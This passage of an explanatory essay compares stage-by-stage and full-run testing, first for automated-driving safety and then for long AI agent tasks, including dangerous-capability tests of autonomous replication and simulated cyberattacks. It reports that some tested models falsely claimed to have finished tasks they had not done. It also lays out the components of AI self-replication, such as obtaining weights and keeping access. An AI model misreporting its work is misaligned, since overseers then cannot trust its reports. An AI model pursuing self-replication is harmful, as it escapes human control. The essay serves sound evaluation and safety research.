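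Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed functional decomposition to reduce the number. Amersbach (2020), in *Functional Decomposition Approach*, develops the method. They divided automated driving into six layers:

- access to the information, such as whether a lorry blocks the view
- reception of it by the sensors
- processing it into objects
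- understanding the situation
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the action

The evaluator sets a pass criterion for each layer and tests the layer only under the conditions that affect it. On a dry road, for example, fog affects a camera but not the brakes.

Testing each layer separately takes fewer tests because the layers' test counts are added instead of multiplied. Suppose there are four layers, each depending on three conditions that affect no other layer, and each condition has ten possible values. Testing the whole system on every combination takes 10¹² tests, while testing each layer alone takes 4 × 10³, or 4,000 in total. In practice the layers share many conditions, so the reduction is smaller.

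Passing a separate test for each layer shows that the whole car is safe only if each layer's permitted output, including its delay, falls within the range of inputs on which the next layer passed. Suppose sensing, interpretation, decision and action all pass, and each takes its permitted 0.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 16 metres before it begins to brake. If the evaluator tested the decision layer without these delays and the car stopped with ten metres to spare, the complete car would still crash.

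Errors can also occur together. A layer that predicts pedestrians' movements may pass a test on clean recorded positions but fail on the flickering positions that a camera produces in rain, much like the coding agent that received neater starting points than it would have created itself. The action layer also affects what the sensors can detect. If a car follows a lorry closely, the lorry blocks its view of the crossing ahead, even though each part of the system may be working exactly as specified. Tests of separate layers miss this problem unless the evaluator derives the sensing conditions from the car's own driving.

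End-to-end planners don't have clear layers to test, because a single model does the whole job. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators examine whether such systems need their own rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Japan's reasons were that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.

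### When the car changes how often a scenario occurs

Functional decomposition and crash reconstruction both concern the chance of a crash within a scenario. Calculating the total risk also requires the frequency of each scenario, which evaluators usually take from recordings of human drivers. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe scenarios as "agnostic of the ADS technology", meaning that the descriptions don't depend on which automated driving system (ADS) is under test. Manufacturers can therefore share a scenario database, but the frequencies can still depend on the system.

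For example, an automated car leaves longer gaps than most people do, so other drivers move into them more often, and the cut-ins in the table rise from 10 to 20 per 1,000 miles. The car still crashes in ten of every million cut-ins, so the scenario test gives the same result. But the risk from cut-ins doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the total for the two scenarios rises by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0.

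Leaving longer gaps can lead other drivers to cut in more often, but it also gives the car more room when they do. If cut-ins double and the chance of a crash in each one halves, the overall risk stays the same. An evaluator who starts every test from a gap recorded between human drivers will miss both effects. She has to measure how often drivers cut in front of the car being tested, and at what distances.

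Simulated traffic could in principle supply those figures before release. nuPlan's standard reactive cars cannot do this because they never change lanes. A learned traffic model can produce cut-ins, but its simulated drivers would have to react to unusually long gaps as real drivers do. A small test fleet with human supervisors is probably the better source. At 20 cut-ins per 1,000 miles, it would record about 200 in 10,000 miles. The figures could still change later if local drivers learn that the automated cars always give way.

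### The crash record without a driver

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to provide a partial check on the simulations. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, again at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at junctions, 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries.

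These results agree in direction with the Chandler simulations. They don't confirm the 82% figure, because the simulations covered fatal crashes in one city with an earlier version of the software, while the road record counts mostly less severe crashes in several cities. At the human rate used by Kalra and Paddock, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so the record provides almost no evidence about the death rate.

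The road record is much stronger evidence than the simulations of whether Waymo's cars reduce crashes overall. It includes every reported crash, even any new kind that the software causes, and it reflects how often each scenario occurs around these cars. If Waymo had prevented the old crashes only to cause as many new ones, the totals wouldn't have fallen so far. The size of the reduction is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers adjusted the human rates for location and for unreported minor crashes, and because Waymo employed those researchers.

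Miles can also accumulate faster after release. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each vehicle drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But those miles would come from several companies with different software, so they couldn't establish the safety of any one system.

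### What the United Nations rules require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their systems are safe "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The safety standard is a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their systems after release.

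The rules did not take effect when the forum adopted them. Countries voted on identical texts under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal procedure takes longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified members that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country under that treaty decides how far to write the rules into its own law.

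The test method behind the rules uses simulation to cover large numbers of scenarios, and track and public-road tests to check the simulator and provide evidence that it can't. Authorities audit the manufacturer's procedures and tools. The manufacturer then combines the evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer doesn't have to meet a single numerical target. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment from June that would make manufacturers document the coverage and limits of each set of simulation tools.

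This flexibility lets a manufacturer explain why its scenario frequencies suit its own car, but it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements had no matching assessment provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a separate unit that could go into different vehicles without a full assessment each time. The UK acknowledged in its paper that the requirements are difficult to divide, and proposed validating the system in actual vehicles, where mismatches between the parts can show up.

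Monitoring near misses and risky situations can correct the summed risk estimate much faster than counting deaths can, because they are far more common. The European Commission tested indicators of such situations on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators may not work as well for automated cars, which may crash for reasons that people don't. Counting how often each scenario occurs avoids that problem. If a manufacturer assumed 10 cut-ins per 1,000 miles, it would expect about 100 in the first 10,000 miles of service. If it found 200 instead, it would know the assumption was wrong and could recalculate the risk before anyone was hurt.

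## Long agent tasks: scoring them stage by stage

The road-safety calculation adds up risks because a crash in any one scenario counts. A long agent task usually succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities of passing each stage are multiplied. An agent that passes each of four stages 10% of the time completes the task about once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who can do only 100 full runs will almost certainly see no success, and the agent probably won't reach the fourth stage in any of them. If she instead starts the agent ten times at the beginning of each stage, she can expect about one success per stage.

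An agent's small chance of success matters most when the task is dangerous. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such chances. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with success rates they measured directly.

### Multiplying milestones

The milestone method has four steps.

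1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. Run the agent from the start several times and record how often it reaches the first milestone.
3. Place the agent in a state where that milestone is already complete, even if it never got there itself, and record how often it reaches the next one. Do the same for every later milestone.
4. Multiply the rates.

Phuong and colleagues prepared the states in step 3 from a human-written "golden" solution. An evaluator can also continue from the agent's own successful runs. Phuong's team combined the success rates with a Bayesian calculation, which prevents a stage with no successes from setting the whole estimate to zero. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four stages and tries each stage ten times, there is an 82% chance that at least one stage has no successes.

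The method's advantage is a smaller random error. If pᵢ is the success rate at stage i and p is the product of all the rates, N tries at each stage give an estimate with a relative error of roughly

√(Σᵢ (1/pᵢ − 1) / N)

compared with √((1/p − 1) / N) for N full runs. With four 10% stages and 100 tries at each, the typical error is about 60% of the true rate. With 100 full runs it is ten times the true rate, and it would take about 28,000 full runs to match the milestone method. Højmark and colleagues show that multiplying stage rates never increases the variance, provided that the agent can complete the task only by way of the milestones.

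### Putting a price on expert help

If an agent can't get through the milestones, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes N possible outputs, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that she thinks will make progress. If she picks the output in position i, she has given log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The method converts the help into an estimated chance of success without her:

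P(task) ≈ Πⱼ 1 / (iⱼ(iⱼ + 1))

where iⱼ is the position she picks at step j. The first position contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These factors sum to 1 over all positions, so they can serve as a rough guess, made in advance, of where the first useful output will be.

The guess is bad for easy steps. If almost every output would make progress, the factor should be close to 1, but the formula caps it at 1/2. Adding ten trivial steps to a task, such as printing a greeting, would divide the estimate by at least 1,024 while hardly changing the agent's real chances.

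### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They used GPT-4o on six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 on the other four. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tried each milestone 100 times. They ran the expert method three times per task, with 16 outputs at every step.

They also scored the full runs in two ways. One counted a run as a success if the final answer was right. The other also required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order.

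| Task | Full runs, final answer right | Full runs, every milestone in order | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
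| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3.0% |

The milestone estimate was below the rate of correct final answers in all ten tasks. In seven of them, the rate was above the estimate's 97.5% interval. The excess was less than two percentage points in the marathon and Collatz tasks, and chance in the 100 full runs could easily explain a gap that small. It was 31 points in the scavenger hunt task and 26 in the freon task.

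The expert method was off by far more. On the doubling task, in which the agent submits 1, 2, 4 and so on, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%. An expert who accepted the model's first choice at each of eight steps would produce that figure, since 1/2⁸ is 0.4%. The method's estimates were low even though the researchers left failed expert runs out of the average, which should have raised them.

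### Routes that the milestones leave out

On average, the milestone method's estimate was two points below the rate at which agents passed every milestone in order in full runs. That rate was itself 12 points below the rate of correct final answers. Most of the shortfall therefore came from runs that succeeded without following the prescribed route.

Agents can leave that route by completing the milestones in a different order, skipping one, guessing an intermediate result, or working it out without submitting it. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone answer was in kilometres per hour. In the scavenger hunt, where each of five puzzles leads to the next file, 33 of the 79 successful runs failed the stricter scoring.

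Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the milestone method. They expect the bias to be larger on more open-ended work. In a large codebase with several faults, for example, an agent could reasonably repair any of them first, so an evaluator who assumes one order will miss most of the ways to succeed.

A shared cause can also make the product too low. Suppose all four stages need the same online service, which works on one day in ten, and the agent never fails when the service is up. Separate tests on random days give each stage a 10% success rate, and the product is 1 in 10,000. But a full run happens within a single day, so it succeeds one time in ten. The product is too low by a factor of 1,000, even though every stage rate is correct.

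### Starting states that are too clean

Stage scores can also be too high. In the earlier two-stage example, the evaluator used neat starting points, but the agent often left itself in worse states. This error compounds over many stages. If prepared starts raise the pass rate from 80% to 90% at each of ten later stages, the product of the stage pass rates is too high by a factor of (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁰, about 3.2.

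To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues started each later stage from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous stage. They also carried over how many of its 30 allowed messages the agent had left. An evaluator who resets the message limit at every stage will overestimate an agent that tends to use most of its messages early.

The program-modification task shows how much the starting state can matter. Only seven of the 100 first-stage attempts succeeded, and their solutions looked poor. Continuing from those solutions gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a person's solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The success rate in full runs, where the agent had to complete both milestones in order, was 1%, but that is one success in 100 runs, which is too few to tell how wrong either estimate was.

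The lower estimate also rested on less evidence than it seemed to, because all 100 second-stage tries began from the same seven histories. If, on average, only one in seven first-stage successes leaves the agent able to finish, there is a 34% chance that none of these seven does. Treating the 100 tries as independent therefore makes the interval far too narrow.

The researchers found in early experiments that starting agents from golden solutions could bias the results in either direction. A prepared start can lower scores, perhaps because some agents work less well with someone else's half-finished job. An evaluator needs a few full runs for comparison to tell which error is larger, or whether the two have cancelled out.

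For a dangerous ability, missing routes are a worse error than clean starts, because a developer might release an agent based on an estimate that is too low. Clean starts may lead only to unnecessary precautions.

### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate how much risk can be ruled out when an agent fails every try at every stage (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026). They use a task with four milestones from Phuong and colleagues' study. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided tries at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues had reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run succeeds.

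But an agent in use may get many tries. If its success rate is p at every stage, it fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 0.088, the highest rate still compatible with 40 failures at 97.5% confidence. The number of safe tries then depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B tries, where each try is one attempt at one stage, such a run can begin in B − 3 places. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

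(B − 3) × p⁴

which stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among its tries, and the chance exceeds 1% at the eleventh. The same 40 failures therefore support a limit of either 169 tries or ten. A coding agent that saves its files after each stage is probably closer to the second case.

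The gap widens as the agent gets more tries. An evaluator might want to show, with the same confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task in a million tries. That takes about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

These guarantees assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent succeeds no more often in use than it does from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the stage tests can't check this, and cite Højmark and colleagues' results as a reason to doubt it. Their example, in which a hidden cause decides every attempt, breaks the second assumption in the same way as the online service above.

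### Component tests and a full simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used both separate tests and full runs. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet, into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that define it), installing it on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access over time. AISI split these into 20 families of tasks and tested each separately, simulating outside services where possible.

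The best of seven models had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest variants. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, which makes it much more lenient than the pass^k measure for customer service agents, which requires every try to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 7% of tries has a pass@10 above 50%. If a full run needed four such successes in a row, the agent would complete it about once in 42,000 attempts.

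AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all may still fail to put them together. The first claim depends on which components are listed, because failing one stops an agent only if it has no way round it. For example, the models failed an identity check completely, which would probably keep them out of ordinary banking, but handled cryptocurrency payments well.

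A failed component test may also be weak evidence about a model's ability. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished when they had done nothing.

AISI's cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks and defence, requires the agent to complete 32 steps in one continuous run. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

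The averages of 22 and 16 steps don't show that Mythos Preview finished the task three times and Opus 4.6 never did. Those three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average.

Results on isolated skills would have been no better a guide. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. An evaluator who treated the range as 32 independent steps of that difficulty would have predicted about four complete runs in 100,000. Many of the range's steps are presumably easier than those tasks, and success at one step may make success at the next more likely.

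AISI reports steps as well as complete runs, but it counts the steps within a continuous attempt. Each step starts from whatever the agent has left behind, so clean starting states can't inflate the count. But the test can't measure how well the agent would do beyond the point where it gets stuck. On another range, with industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI couldn't say whether it was bad at attacking the industrial part. A separate test starting in the industrial part would have helped.

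### Ten attempts and a limited budget

Full runs are expensive, so there are usually few of them. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Ten failures in ten attempts would rule out only rates above 26%, at 95% confidence, which is not reassuring when the task is a serious attack.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The improvement from three to six could easily be due to chance. The newer version also finished the industrial range in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that range before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

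A full run can also fail because the evaluator stopped it too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The budget an agent needs grows with the time a person would take to do the task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model, and might have attributed it to the models' abilities instead of the token limit.

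The simulated network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so even an unlimited full run on the range would not show how detection at one step affects later ones. In a real company, a careless fifth step might alert someone who then makes the twentieth step impossible. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and plans to add defenders who respond.

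### Stage scores as a diagnosis

Stage scores are most useful for finding out where agents fail. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can replicate published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, divides the work into three stages. Its 39 cases contain 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit, about 80 each. If an agent passes most checkpoints in the early stages but few in the last, its developer can see that the last stage needs work. A single pass-or-fail result for the whole task would not show this.

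Stage-by-stage scores can also show progress before any agent succeeds. If one model completes 5 of 32 steps on average and its successor completes 16, the successor has improved, although both have a success rate of zero. But the count treats all steps as equal, and a single hard step near the end can keep the success rate at zero while the average rises. Only full runs can show that an agent can finish the task, or how often it does.

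Engineers who study rare failures have long combined the two approaches, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators borrow their methods. In one family of these methods, multilevel splitting, the evaluator starts many runs from the beginning and saves the state of each run that reaches a certain level of progress. The evaluator then continues from those saved states many times, saves the runs that reach the next level, and so on. If a task had four stages, each with a 10% success rate, 1,000 tries per stage would estimate the overall success rate with a relative error of about 19%, or more if the saved states differed a lot in quality. Each stage starts from states the agent reached itself, and a measure of progress that accepts several routes would exclude fewer successes than a fixed list of milestones does.

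Incomplete runs can also help estimate rare failures. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Davidov and colleagues (2026) study series of model outputs that may end before anything unsafe appears, and calculate a lower limit on how many outputs a model is likely to produce before its first unsafe one. AISI is developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, but still lists this as an open question.

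Multilevel splitting, like DeepMind's replay suite, depends on restoring saved states exactly, so it works better for simulated networks and coding agents in sealed containers than for live websites.
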